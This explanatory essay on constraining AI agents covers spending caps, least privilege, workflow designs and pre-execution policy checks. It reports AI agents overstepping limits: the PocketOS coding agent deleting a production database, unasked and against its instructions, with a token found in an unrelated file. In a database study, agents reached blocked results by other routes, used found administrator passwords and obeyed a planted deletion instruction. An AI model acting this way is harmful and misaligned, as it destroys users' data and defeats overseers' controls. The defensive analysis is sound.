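A total cap can also shorten the time to detection. At $1,000 a minute, a runaway agent reaches a $4,000 cap in four minutes. If reaching the cap suspends the agent until a person reviews it, the fault costs no more than $4,000, even over a long weekend.

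A slower fault may never reach the cap. The agent could pay out $2,330 in wrong refunds every hour, on top of $1,670 in legitimate ones, without triggering anything. Over a day, the wrong refunds would come to about $56,000, nearly as much as in the worst hour without a total cap. The fault would show up as a rise in daily refunds from $40,000 to as much as $96,000, so the shop also needs a daily cap or alert.

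The details of the counter matter:

- If each copy of the agent keeps its own count, two copies can pay out $8,000.
- If two refunds check the total at the same moment, both may pass when there is room for only one.
- If the count resets on the hour, the agent can pay $4,000 just before eleven and another $4,000 just after.

One counter for all copies, which reserves the money before each refund and covers the last 60 minutes, avoids all three problems.

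The bound is useful for refunds because each one is small compared with the damage the shop fears. The agent that erased 48,218 files removed about 470 a second, too fast for anyone to intervene. If it deleted them one at a time, a limit of five deletions a minute would also have saved nearly all of them. But a rate limit doesn't help when a single action can destroy everything, as in the PocketOS case.

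### How PocketOS lost its database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. The main accounts are Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the founder of PocketOS, and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, from its hosting company, Railway.

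The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it hit a credential mismatch and, without being asked, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk). It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single deletion request. Within nine seconds, the request had deleted the volume, which held the production database.

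Cursor's instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but the course of events shows several places where a limit could have stopped it:

| What happened | What would have stopped it |
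|---|---|
| The agent found a token in an unrelated file | A sandbox that shows the agent only the files its task needs |
| The token, made for managing web domains, could also delete volumes | A token that allows only changes to domains |
| The agent sent a request straight to Railway | A network rule that blocks Railway's interface during this task |
| A request from staging work reached a production volume | Separate accounts, with no production token where the staging agent runs |
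| Railway deleted the volume at once | A delay before deletion becomes final |
| The backups disappeared with the volume | Backups that the same token cannot delete |

A cap on the number of requests would have made no difference, because one was enough.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane says that Railway offered no way to do so, and that nothing warned PocketOS that a token made for domains could delete volumes. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make that option obvious. As Abdelwahab describes them, these limits restrict where a token works but not which operations it allows, so a token made for managing production's domains might still have been able to delete production's database.

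The request also bypassed a protection on Railway's website, which gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. Deletions through the programming interface still took effect immediately, although another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained that such deletions were permanent and that the documentation said so.

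PocketOS's own backups were on the volume they were meant to protect. The newest one it could restore was three months old, and its customers spent Saturday serving drivers whose bookings had vanished. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full. In November 2026, while renumbering pages for the law professor William Baude, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Baude recovered them because Dropbox had also kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them, according to Cross.

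Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and now also delays the deletion of backups. These delays protect volumes but not the data inside a running database. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased tables with a database command asked for the same recovery, and was told on the forum that Railway could not undo the deletion without backups the customer had set up.

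### Testing limits on nine databases

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tested the effect of limits when an agent sends commands directly to the database. They registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, and published the results in November 2026. The study has two layers, one without a model and one with live agents.

In the layer without a model, scripts carried out 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or running a staging clean-up on production. The scripts ran on four databases, with different permissions and with or without backups. In the other layer, agents worked for a simulated shop on nine database systems, in 9,468 trials. Many requests involved a hazard the agent wasn't warned about. One was to free some space on a disk reported as 95% full, and another was to tidy up production by removing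 whatever the application didn't use.

Every fiftieth production record was under a legal hold. A trial counted as a permanent loss if the agent deleted or altered one of these records when the task didn't require it, and the database's own recovery features could not restore it.

Kaya and colleagues ran the agents' six small open-weight models on a laptop and did not test frontier models. They used these models to generate realistic mistakes, so the study is better evidence about what happens after a mistake than about how often a leading model makes one.

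The table shows the share of trials with a permanent loss for the four main models. Each figure comes from about 432 trials. "Default" means the access each database's quick-start guide provides, often administrator access, and "restricted" means a least-privilege setup.

| Database | Any protected record, default | Any protected record, restricted | Original records only, default | Original records only, restricted |
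|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | under 1% | 0% | under 1% |
| ClickHouse | 4% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| MongoDB | 7% | under 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| OpenSearch | 11% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Kafka | 11% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13% | under 1% | 11% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 14% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| MySQL | 15% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| SQLite | 16% | no user accounts | 6% | no user accounts |

In 215 of the 392 trials with a loss under default access, the agent destroyed protected records in a backup copy of the orders table while the originals survived. Most of these trials used the request to tidy up production, which listed the tables to keep and left out the backup, so the agents were following the request literally. The last two columns exclude such trials. The researchers added that count after seeing the first results.

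Under default access, the loss rate ranged from 3% to 17% across models, and varied about as widely across databases. The task mattered more than the model or the database. Agents lost protected records in 49% of the trials that asked them to tidy up production and 35% of those that asked them to free disk space. They lost none when someone announced a code freeze and asked only for a count of cancelled orders.

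Cassandra did well because it saves a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. Valkey did badly partly because the study put production data in the database that every connection opens first, so an agent that meant to clear staging but forgot to switch databases wiped production instead. This accounts for 23 of Valkey's 57 losses. MySQL keeps a log of changes by default, which can help rebuild lost data, but the test setup cleared it before each trial.

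#### What least privilege prevented

Most of the restricted setups followed the vendors' documentation. They generally blocked commands that destroy a whole table or database but let the agent delete or edit individual records, because applications need to do that. In the scripted layer, least privilege stopped all 12 cases of dropped tables and similar objects and all nine harmful changes to a table's structure. It stopped only three of 12 mass deletions and none of six mass updates.

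The agent trials followed the same pattern. On Valkey, nearly all losses of original records came from commands that wipe a whole database. The restricted setup blocked those commands, and the losses disappeared. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, the loss of original records hardly changed. Between a third and just over half of that loss came from a support note with a planted instruction to delete cancelled orders, and the permissions allowed those deletions.

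Sometimes the agent found another way to the same result. In the disk-space task, it deleted rows from the same table after a refusal in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. Preventing that requires a rule that examines each command. Some agents also got around their restrictions by using an administrator's password they found in the data, so a narrow credential offers little protection if the agent can find a broader one.

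These comparisons are less certain than they look, because the hundreds of trials per database reused 12 kinds of task, and repeating a task usually gave the same outcome. When Kaya and colleagues treated each kind of task as one observation, no single database showed a statistically clear benefit for original records. The explanation for the pattern is still convincing, because the losses continued except where permissions blocked the commands that caused them.

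#### What backups restored

Backups had the clearest effect. The scripted mistakes caused permanent loss in 68 of 80 cases without preparation, and in none after the researchers set up the minimum backup each vendor documents. The conditions were ideal because the backup was fresh and no legitimate work had happened since. SQLite's backup is a plain copy of the file, so restoring it in a real shop would erase every order placed after the copy.

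Restoring data doesn't necessarily restore permissions. One scripted mistake created a new administrator account, and on MySQL and MariaDB that account remained after the recovery. A team that restores a database after an incident should check the database's user accounts separately.

Backups are also of little use if nobody notices the damage. In at least a fifth of the harmful trials, the agent gave no usable report, usually because it reached its limit of 15 turns first. The shop should therefore compare the payment provider's records with its own rather than wait for the agent to report a problem, since the possible loss grows every minute until someone notices.

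### The cost of tight limits

Restricting access did little measurable harm to ordinary work in the database study. The largest drop in success on simple control tasks was 9 percentage points, on Cassandra, and it could have been due to chance. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, the small models completed only 8% to 26% of these tasks even with default access, so any drop there would have been hard to detect. The restrictions also blocked legitimate requests to change a table's structure.

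The shop's $4,000 hourly cap could interrupt the agent on ordinary afternoons. The average is $1,670 an hour only if requests arrive evenly around the clock. If all 1,000 arrive within ten hours, the average during those hours is $4,000, so any busier hour would exceed the cap. The shop should therefore base the cap on its busiest normal hours, even though this raises the worst-case loss.

Requests can still exceed the limit on an unusual day. If a batch of lamps arrives broken and 150 customers each request $40 in the same hour, the code pays the first 100 and stops. The other 50 wait a little longer if their requests go to a person, but they may not come back if the agent tells them that the shop has refused.

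People who are asked to approve each request an agent makes for more access may start approving them without reading. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's permission requests, though many of those requests were probably fine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends judging a least-privilege system by wrongly refused requests, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks it prevents.

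Parkinson and colleagues propose lending agents extra access for a limited time. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and borrows more from a budget that refills gradually. Powerful permissions cost more, and so does any borrowing that brings the session closer to a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of that combination the session has already had, the price is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ). For the combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to act externally, the multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two, and the system always refuses the third. The agent can see the prices, but separate software enforces the budget. The idea is untested, and they leave open whether agents would use the prices sensibly.

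The refund agent hardly needs such a scheme, because it does the same job with the same three tools every day. A coding agent may need to read one repository in the morning and change another in the afternoon. Any fixed set of permissions for such an agent will either block some legitimate work or allow more than most tasks need.

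## Dividing the work between code and the model

Permissions and caps limit the harm a run can do, but they don't settle who chooses the next step. In the refund process, ordinary code could run everything and call the model only to read the customer's message. Or the model could run everything and call tools as it sees fit. The table lists these two designs and three in between, from most to least fixed:

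| Design | What the model decides in a refund | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow with model calls inside it | What the message means and how to word the reply | Required steps always run, in the right order |
| State machine | What to do in each state, with only the tools that state permits | The model can't call the refund tool until the order check has passed |
| Plan that code validates first | Which steps to take, before any of them runs | Rejecting a bad plan costs almost nothing |
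| Program the model writes once | The whole procedure, but only once | Engineers can test the program before it handles a customer |
| Free loop | Every step, as it goes along | It can handle requests nobody foresaw |

The program could also go at the top of the table, since it is as fixed as any workflow once it runs.

### Workflows that people write

In a workflow, code fixes the order of the steps and calls the model inside some of them. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Alibaba in which an expert writes the procedure as a program, called a blueprint. The model handles bounded jobs, such as interpreting an error log, and never chooses which branch the program takes.

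One blueprint diagnoses Java servers that run out of memory. The diagnosis requires a copy of the server's memory, and making the copy freezes the server, which customers notice if it is still handling their requests. The program therefore makes the copy only after the server has stopped receiving traffic. Before Alibaba added this check, about six incidents a quarter involved a copy from a live server, and afterwards none did.

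Another blueprint investigates crashes in an Android app. It stops if it can't match a crash to a source file, whereas an unconstrained agent would make up a plausible cause. False alarms fell from about 30% of tickets to 8%. These are the company's own before-and-after figures, without a control group, but in both cases it is clear how the check prevents the error.

Qiu and colleagues also used TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips under explicit requirements, such as a budget, and common-sense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant. With the same model, the blueprint agent met every requirement in 35.6% of tasks, compared with 18.0% for ATLAS, a team of agents that work from prompts. To check whether the gap came from rules that only the blueprint contained, the researchers added those rules to the other agents' prompts and reran 100 tasks. The blueprint agent scored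 37.2 and ATLAS, the best of the others, scored 24.5.

The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is doubtful because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The paper reports 11 violations of common-sense rules in 1,000 trips, yet about 46% of the blueprint agent's plans broke at least one such rule. The agent's pass rates all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 180, the size of the benchmark's validation set, so it may not have been tested on the same 1,000 tasks as the other agents. The rerun's score is described as the average of two rates, but those rates average about 71% in the main results, so 37.2 must measure something else.

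The comparison is easier to trust for a single rule. A simple agent given the restaurant rule in its prompt broke it 156 times, while the coded check allowed no repeats. The blueprint mostly left the traveller's explicit requirements to the model, and there it had more violations than ATLAS (336 against 265).

Code can control a workflow without fixing every step in advance. In Qi and colleagues' LLM-as-Code design, code can prompt the model to choose the next stage and branch on the answer. It can also run an open-ended search as a loop, setting the maximum number of steps and the stopping test.

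LLM-as-Code also shortens the model's input. If function A calls B and B calls C, the input includes the full history of A and B while the model works on C. When C finishes, B keeps only a one-line summary of it. The input therefore grows with the depth of nesting rather than the number of steps, which should reduce the loss of accuracy over long records.

Qi and colleagues built a computer-use agent this way with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It completed 93.5% of browser tasks and 80.0% of tasks that span several applications, using at most 15 steps. The model by itself completed 78.5% and 60.2%, with up to 100 steps. They covered only three of the benchmark's domains. They also didn't test their agent without the coded loop, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the loop.

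### State machines and validated plans

A state machine lists the states a process can be in and the permitted moves between them. The shop might use the states "reading the request", "order checked", "refund approved" and "refund paid", and give the model the refund tool only in "refund approved". Within a state, the model can still choose some actions, such as asking the customer another question.

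A validated plan gives the model more control because the model proposes all the steps. Code then checks the plan and rejects it if, for example, the refund comes before the order lookup. *Harness as an Asset* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which the model breaks an engineering problem into subtasks and states their dependencies, and code works out the order. Qi and colleagues point out that a wrong plan will still run exactly as written if it passes the check.

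Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tested whether such constraints make agents more reproducible. One task was to calculate expected losses on 12 loans, four of them deliberately invalid, and the other was to classify ten contract clauses. Each task had four steps in a fixed order. Two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, ran each task 100 times in each of three conditions.

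In the first condition the agent had its tools and no constraints. In the second, a harness fixed the order of the states, gave each state exactly one tool, checked the tool's output and retried failures a limited number of times. The third added a check of the agent's plan. Dhage counted a run as reproducible if its complete record exactly matched the most common record in its group:

| Task | Model | No constraints | State machine | State machine and validated plan |
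|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses | Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contract clauses | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Loan losses | Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contract clauses | Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The state machine alone helped Gemma with the loans but made both models less reproducible on the contract. Its small effect on Qwen's loan results could be chance. Dhage then compared the parts of the records separately. In successful runs, the tools, states and outputs were almost identical with or without the harness. The variation was in the plan, which the model wrote as free text before it started. One plan might contain "load_document" and another "Load Document", and the strict comparison treated them as different.

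In the third condition, the model had to write its plan as a list of states and tools in a set format. Code rejected any plan that didn't fit the state machine, and the model could try again twice. The abstract gives a reproducibility of 1.000 for all four combinations, but the results table gives 0.98 for Qwen on the loans, where the model failed to call a tool in two runs.

Much of the improvement comes from how Dhage measured it. Once a plan passed, the harness logged a standard version instead of the model's own text, so differences in wording no longer appeared in the log. The states also had a fixed order, and each had only one tool, so in effect only one plan could pass and the model had no planning left to do.

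Reproducible wording makes records easier for an auditor to compare, but it doesn't prove that the agent acted correctly, since 100 identical records can all contain the same wrong refund. The wording can also differ between runs in which the agent took the same actions. In this experiment, 97% to 100% of runs already succeeded before Dhage added the plan check, so the check could raise the success rate by at most three percentage points. A team that sees its runs diverge should first find out whether the actions differ or only their descriptions.

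With both constraints, the agents used 15% to 17% fewer tokens than with none, although the plan check added 2% to 5%. Qwen took 14% to 25% less time than it did without constraints, but Gemma took 41% to 47% more. Gemma may have needed more attempts to write a valid plan, but Dhage didn't count the attempts.

### Programs the model writes once

Some processes take intelligence to design but not to carry out. In *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a short function from a specification, and the function goes into a template that engineers have already tested. The program must then pass a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run and a comparison with known correct answers. After that, it runs without the model choosing any steps. *Separating Intelligence from Execution* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which an agent tries out the available tools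 and writes a workflow file, which an engine runs from then on.

Writing the program uses tokens once and saves them on every later use, so

uses needed to break even = tokens to write the program ÷ tokens saved per use.

On a benchmark of function calls, writing a program took 9,600 tokens, while asking the model directly took 552 per request. The program therefore starts to save tokens after about 17 uses, which the shop would reach within half an hour on an average day. The model wrote a wrong program for 16 of the 400 tasks. The comparison with known answers is meant to catch such programs before anyone uses them, but it requires a set of correct answers.

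Code without a model is bad at extracting information from messy text. On 5,680 scanned invoices, a program that used only text-matching patterns extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly, while a model working alone extracted 80.0%. Fixed code that called the model for each extraction also got 80.0%, and it did better on individual invoice lines (80.4% against 74.5%). It was also usually faster than the model alone, although retries occasionally took up to three minutes.

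Trooskens and colleagues therefore recommend pure code where every step has a definite answer, code with model calls where the overall process is known but some steps need interpretation, and free agents only where nobody knows the steps in advance. The refund process belongs in the second group, whether a person or a model writes the code.

### Free loops with a fixed exit

In a free loop, the model chooses each step and when to stop. Fixing a bug might take three file lookups or thirty, and engineers don't have to predict the number in advance.

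Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose to keep this freedom inside what they call a Deterministic Envelope:

accepted state → free work → exit check → next accepted state

The agent can use any method, but the system accepts its output only after it passes an exit check. The conditions of that check are set beforehand, and the agent can't change them.

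Their example is a coding agent that adds validation of bank account numbers to a payment service. The service must reject invalid numbers with a particular error, all existing tests must still pass, and the agent must not add unapproved libraries or edit the acceptance tests. Suppose the agent does the task three times. Two runs produce different code that passes every check, and the process treats them as equivalent. The third produces working code that uses an unapproved library, so the check rejects it. But if the requirement doesn't cover lower-case letters, two accepted versions may handle them differently.

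How much freedom the model should have depends on how easily someone can check the result and whether its effects can be undone. Reversible work that is easy to check can go through automatically. An irreversible action needs a strict check before it happens, and if the result is also hard to check, a person should approve it or the model should not do it at all. A refund agent in an envelope could investigate freely and draft an email, but it could not send the email until the draft passed the check. Mandl and colleagues have not tested the idea in practice.

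### Why valid form does not make a value true

In every design, code has to read at least some of the model's answers. Most systems use JSON, a text format for labelled values, for these answers, with a schema that lists the permitted fields and their types. The schema for a refund might require an order number as text and an amount as a number.

Constrained decoding can guarantee this format, which prompting alone can't. *ExtractBench* (2026) explains that the provider turns the schema into a grammar or a small state machine that tracks which tokens could validly come next. At each step, the software sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, and the model picks from the rest. After the label "amount", the model can write a digit but not the word "forty". The value can still be wrong, for example if the model writes 400 when the right answer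 is 40.

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* documentation describes a setting that guarantees that tool calls follow the required format, and OpenAI has offered a similar setting since August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that a model with the setting matched complex schemas 100% of the time, compared with less than 40% for an older model without it. However, providers support only part of the schema language, and *ExtractBench* warns that large or deeply nested schemas can fail or make extracted values less accurate.

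Constrained decoding corrects a wrong value only when the error is in its format. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave five small models 14 tasks. Four of them followed the schema in only 79% to 93% of tasks without the constraint, but all five followed it in every task with the constraint. Two models that had written a price as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, now wrote the correct number. But one model that had to search the web and send an email did only the search, with or without the constraint, because the schema allowed a single call. Another model made both calls, but the email it sent read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

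Larger models make such mistakes too. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, which nearly always followed the schema. The best model got 83.0% of the values right for ordinary text and 67.2% for text from scanned documents. One answer changed "country music artist" to "American country music artist", although the source didn't support the nationality. The share of harmful errors is probably lower than the share of values marked wrong, because the scoring rejects "United States" where the expected answer is "American", but values such as order numbers do need to match exactly.

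*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the schema's own effect on tool calls. For the Llama and Mistral models, which already wrote valid calls, adding the schema changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. For a Qwen model, it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5 points.

### Splitting the refund process

Values are safest when the model doesn't have to write them, so the shop's model should pass an order number and let code look up the price, card and address rather than copy them from the conversation. The schema can list the customer's own order numbers as the only allowed values, so that the model can't name another customer's order.

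Code should also do the arithmetic. Suppose a customer bought four glasses at $10 each and two arrived broken. The model outputs the item and the number broken, and code multiplies the price by two and subtracts any earlier refund for the same glasses.

When the model has to supply a value, code can check it against stored records. For example, the number of broken glasses can't exceed the four in the order, and the parcel can't have arrived broken if the carrier still has it.

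Trooskens and colleagues apply the same split to health insurance claims for a group of diabetes and weight-loss drugs. The model reads the patient's notes and fills in four fields: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, whether earlier treatments failed, a blood sugar value, and the body mass index. Code sends an implausible blood sugar value to a person and then applies the insurer's rules. But if the model wrongly reports that the patient has diabetes, a range check won't catch the error, and the code will approve the claim.

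For the shop, the division could look like this:

| Step | Who does it | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Code | The account and its orders |
| Read the message | Model | An order number, an item, a quantity and a reason from a fixed list that includes "unclear" |
| Check the order | Code | Whether it is inside the returns window, and how much remains unrefunded |
| Compare the complaint with the customer's photo | Model | "Matches", "does not match" or "unclear" |
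| Decide | Code, or a person if the case is unclear or the refund exceeds $200 | Approval or refusal |
| Calculate and pay | Code | The amount and the provider's confirmation |
| Write the reply | Model | A text with blanks for the amount and date |
| Fill in the blanks and send | Code | The finished email |

Code, not the model, writes the refund amount in the email, and only after the provider has confirmed the payment, so the email can't promise a refund that failed. This split also leaves fewer decisions that instructions hidden in a customer's message can influence. But the model can still misread a complaint such as "It came in pieces", and the shop will then issue a refund for the wrong reason, even though the code gets the amount right.

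### What production teams built

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed agents and found that 16 of the agents followed structured workflows. An insurance approval agent, for example, always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model has freedom only within each stage. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, in a sandbox with automated tests.

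Of the 60 people who answered the survey's question about steps, 68% said their agent runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes (one passage of the paper says "fewer than 10"), and 47% said fewer than five. In the interviews, teams said they deliberately gave up some autonomy for control and reliability.

The study didn't include failed projects for comparison, so it shows what these teams chose but not whether the choice made their agents succeed. The interviews began with the researchers' own contacts, and most of the teams were in the Americas. Pan and colleagues collected the data between April and November 2025, when the teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Models have improved so much since then that the step limits in particular may be out of date.

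Coding tools already rely less on fixed steps. Mandl and colleagues compared the documentation of several of them in October 2026. Claude Code can intercept individual actions for approval, OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox with rules about what needs approval, and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a separate copy of the code and can't approve its own changes. All three limit what the agent can affect but let it choose its own steps. This approach suits coding because tests can check much of the result.

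### Brittleness and upkeep

The main objection to fixed workflows is that they handle only the cases their designers foresaw. A customer's request to exchange a broken lamp for two smaller ones doesn't fit the refund table, but an agent not bound by a workflow might work out what to do.

Qiu and colleagues found this limit in their own tests. The blueprint agent completed 97.0% of simulated household chores, which follow a few standard patterns, and a free agent completed 91.0%. On 30 simulated science tasks, the blueprint agent solved 56.7% and the free agent 43.3%, but both failed at several kinds of task, such as growing plants, that require discoveries no fixed procedure can anticipate.

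The usual reply is to have the workflow hand off cases it doesn't cover. In the refund table, "unclear" sends the case to a person. *Auto* (2026) describes an automatic version, in which a compiled program passes unfamiliar inputs to the full agent. The system records what the agent does and includes it in the next version of the program, so the workflow gradually covers more cases. But this works only if the system detects that a case is unfamiliar. If the model labels the lamp exchange as an ordinary return, the customer will get a $40 refund instead of an exchange.

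Someone also has to update a workflow's code whenever the shop's policy changes. An agent without a fixed workflow might flag a rule that no longer makes sense, but a workflow will apply it until someone corrects it.

The initial effort can be modest. Three of Alibaba's blueprints have 87, 290 and 332 lines of code. People wrote 53 workflows with a model's help, and more than 90% passed a basic test within five rounds of revision. Some of the rest didn't pass because the business rules contradicted each other, a problem the company would have had to resolve anyway. These figures cover writing the workflows, not maintaining them over the years.

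Free agents need maintenance too. Pan and colleagues report that switching to a new model can break an agent whose prompts and tests suit the old one, so some teams keep the old model running alongside the new one. A workflow's coded steps stay the same when the model changes, but its model calls still need retesting.

Better models may reduce the need for fixed steps, especially in open-ended work, but the shop can use different designs for different requests. It could use the workflow for ordinary refunds and send the lamp exchange to an agent that chooses its own steps. That agent could look up orders and stock and propose an exchange, but it would have no tool to carry out the exchange.

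## Checking each action before it runs

Whichever design the shop chooses, a refund is only a proposal until the policy check allows it. Suppose a customer reports a broken lamp, and the model outputs a refund call with an order number and an amount of $40. The system then takes five steps:

1. The harness holds the call instead of running it.
2. The check looks up the order in the shop's own records.
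3. It compares the proposal and the order with the rules.
4. It allows the refund, refuses it or escalates it to a person.
5. It records the decision.

Many harnesses already have a hook for this, which lets developers run their own code before a tool runs. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, lists such hooks in Claude Code, Cursor and LangChain, among others.

The lookup is necessary because the model's arguments may be wrong. He and Yu's prototype for managing cloud servers hides the servers' real names from the model. If the model proposes shutting down "Node-A7x", the check translates that placeholder and judges the request by the server's actual state. If the check can't get the data it needs, it refuses the request. The shop's check should do the same, since one that lets refunds through whenever the database is slow offers little protection.

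The record should let someone reconstruct the decision later. The O'Reilly piece recommends storing the data the check used, the version of the rules, the result and the receipt from the outside system. He and Yu also put a hash of each entry into the next one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain.

### Three conditions for the checker

Security engineers call this kind of checker a reference monitor. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) takes the concept from a 1972 report by James Anderson. A reference monitor must be small enough for people to verify, and the program it checks must not be able to bypass or alter it.

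Bypassing is the hardest to rule out, because a control can check only actions that pass through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) ran a fixed set of 15 actions through several arrangements of real controls. One arrangement, which combined a gateway in front of the tools with the harness's own permission checks, covered all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, such as writing files and opening network connections directly, took effect without any check. The refund agent can't run commands, and only the code behind the check holds the payment credential, so every refund has to go through the check.

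The shop should keep the rules and the checking code where the agent has no write permission. In Zhang's framework, neither agents nor ordinary users can change a rule while the system runs, and anyone who wants to relax a rule must go through an approval board.

A short rule in a simple language is easiest to verify. Uchibeke's rules can only compare values or test whether a value is on a list, so every check finishes quickly. Sistla and colleagues write their policies in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so they can prove statements such as "no allowed sequence of actions reads a sensitive file and then connects to the network". The proof covers the rules, but the operating system and the software that observes the agent's actions also have to work correctly.

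### The refund rule

The shop's rule fits in a few lines:

```
check_refund(customer, order_number, amount):
    order = look up order_number in the order database

    if there is no such order                         → refuse
    if the order does not belong to customer          → refuse
    if it has no delivery date,
       or delivery was more than 30 days ago          → refuse
    if amount ≤ 0
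       or amount > order.paid − order.refunded        → refuse
    if amount > $200                                  → escalate
    otherwise                                         → allow
```

The system takes the customer's identity from the login because the model could name whichever customer owns the order. It runs the checks that can refuse a refund before the one that escalates it, so nobody has to review a request that would be refused anyway, such as a $500 refund on a $40 lamp.

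Here are three proposals and what the rule does with them:

| Proposal | What the check finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $40 for a broken lamp | Delivered six days ago, $40 paid, nothing refunded | Allow |
| $120 for a set of chairs | Delivered ten days ago, $120 paid, $40 already refunded, so $80 remains | Refuse |
| $40 for a lamp that the customer wants to exchange for two smaller ones | Delivered four days ago, $40 paid, nothing refunded | Allow |

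The refund for the unwanted lamp passes every check because the order is real, the amount is right and the customer is entitled to return the lamp. But it is wrong because the customer asked for an exchange. The model introduced the error earlier, when it turned the message into a proposal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that planning steps, retrieved documents and model-written arguments can all separate an agent's action from the original request.

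The shop could add a "refund or exchange" question to its returns form and have the rule compare the answer with the proposal. That would catch this error for customers who use the form, but for those who email, the answer would again come from the model.

### Languages for writing rules

The shop can write this rule as ordinary code. Organisations with many agents or many rules often prefer a separate language for rules, so that people can read and change them without editing the rest of the program.

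*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language for agents. Each rule names an event, some conditions and a response. In the paper's example, the event is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or tell the model to reconsider, though the last response isn't deterministic.

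*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments. A rule might allow a Slack message only if the recipient is "alice". The system applies the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that matches no rule.

Open Policy Agent and Cedar are general policy engines, which companies also use to decide what people and ordinary programs may do. The shop's code would send the engine the facts (the customer, the proposed refund, the order's data) and get a decision back. The prototype by He and Yu uses Open Policy Agent this way.

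| System | Form of a rule | If no rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | When this event occurs and these conditions hold, respond like this | The action runs |
| Progent | Allow or forbid this tool when its arguments meet these conditions | The system blocks the action |
| Cedar | Permit or forbid this caller to take this action on this resource | The engine refuses the action |
| Open Policy Agent | Compute a decision from the facts supplied | The author of the rules decides |

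### Allowlists and denylists

The last column reflects a choice between a denylist, which names what the agent may not do and allows everything else, and an allowlist, which names what it may do and blocks everything else. The choice matters most when the rules leave something out. Suppose the shop adds a tool for issuing store credit and nobody updates the rules. A denylist would let the agent issue $400 in credit unchecked, while an allowlist would block the tool, and someone would probably complain within a day.

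AgentSpec's tests include both rules that list what is allowed and rules that list what is forbidden. One rule lets a household robot pour liquid only onto objects on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, so it protects a laptop even if nobody thought of laptops. By contrast, a model-drafted rule against deleting sensitive files recognised only the kinds of files named in its examples and missed similar ones.

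An allowlist suits the refund agent, which needs only three tools, better than an agent whose legitimate actions vary from day to day.

### Sequences and running totals

The refund rule doesn't catch split refunds. If a customer returns a $300 mirror, the agent can propose two refunds of $150. Each is below $200 and within the unrefunded amount, so both go through without human review. The rule should instead escalate when `order.refunded + amount` exceeds $200. For a customer with several orders, it may need to use the total refunded across all of them.

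Uchibeke acknowledges the same weakness in the Open Agent Passport, a specification for policy checks. The specification evaluates each call separately, so many small transfers could add up to more than the policy would allow in one transfer. A draft of the next version adds running totals.

Other rules depend on what happened earlier. Sistla and colleagues describe an agent that uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a confidential inventory into the report, and then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, so a rule based only on the command can't distinguish them. Tether labels each file, and the report becomes confidential when the inventory is copied into it, so Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second.

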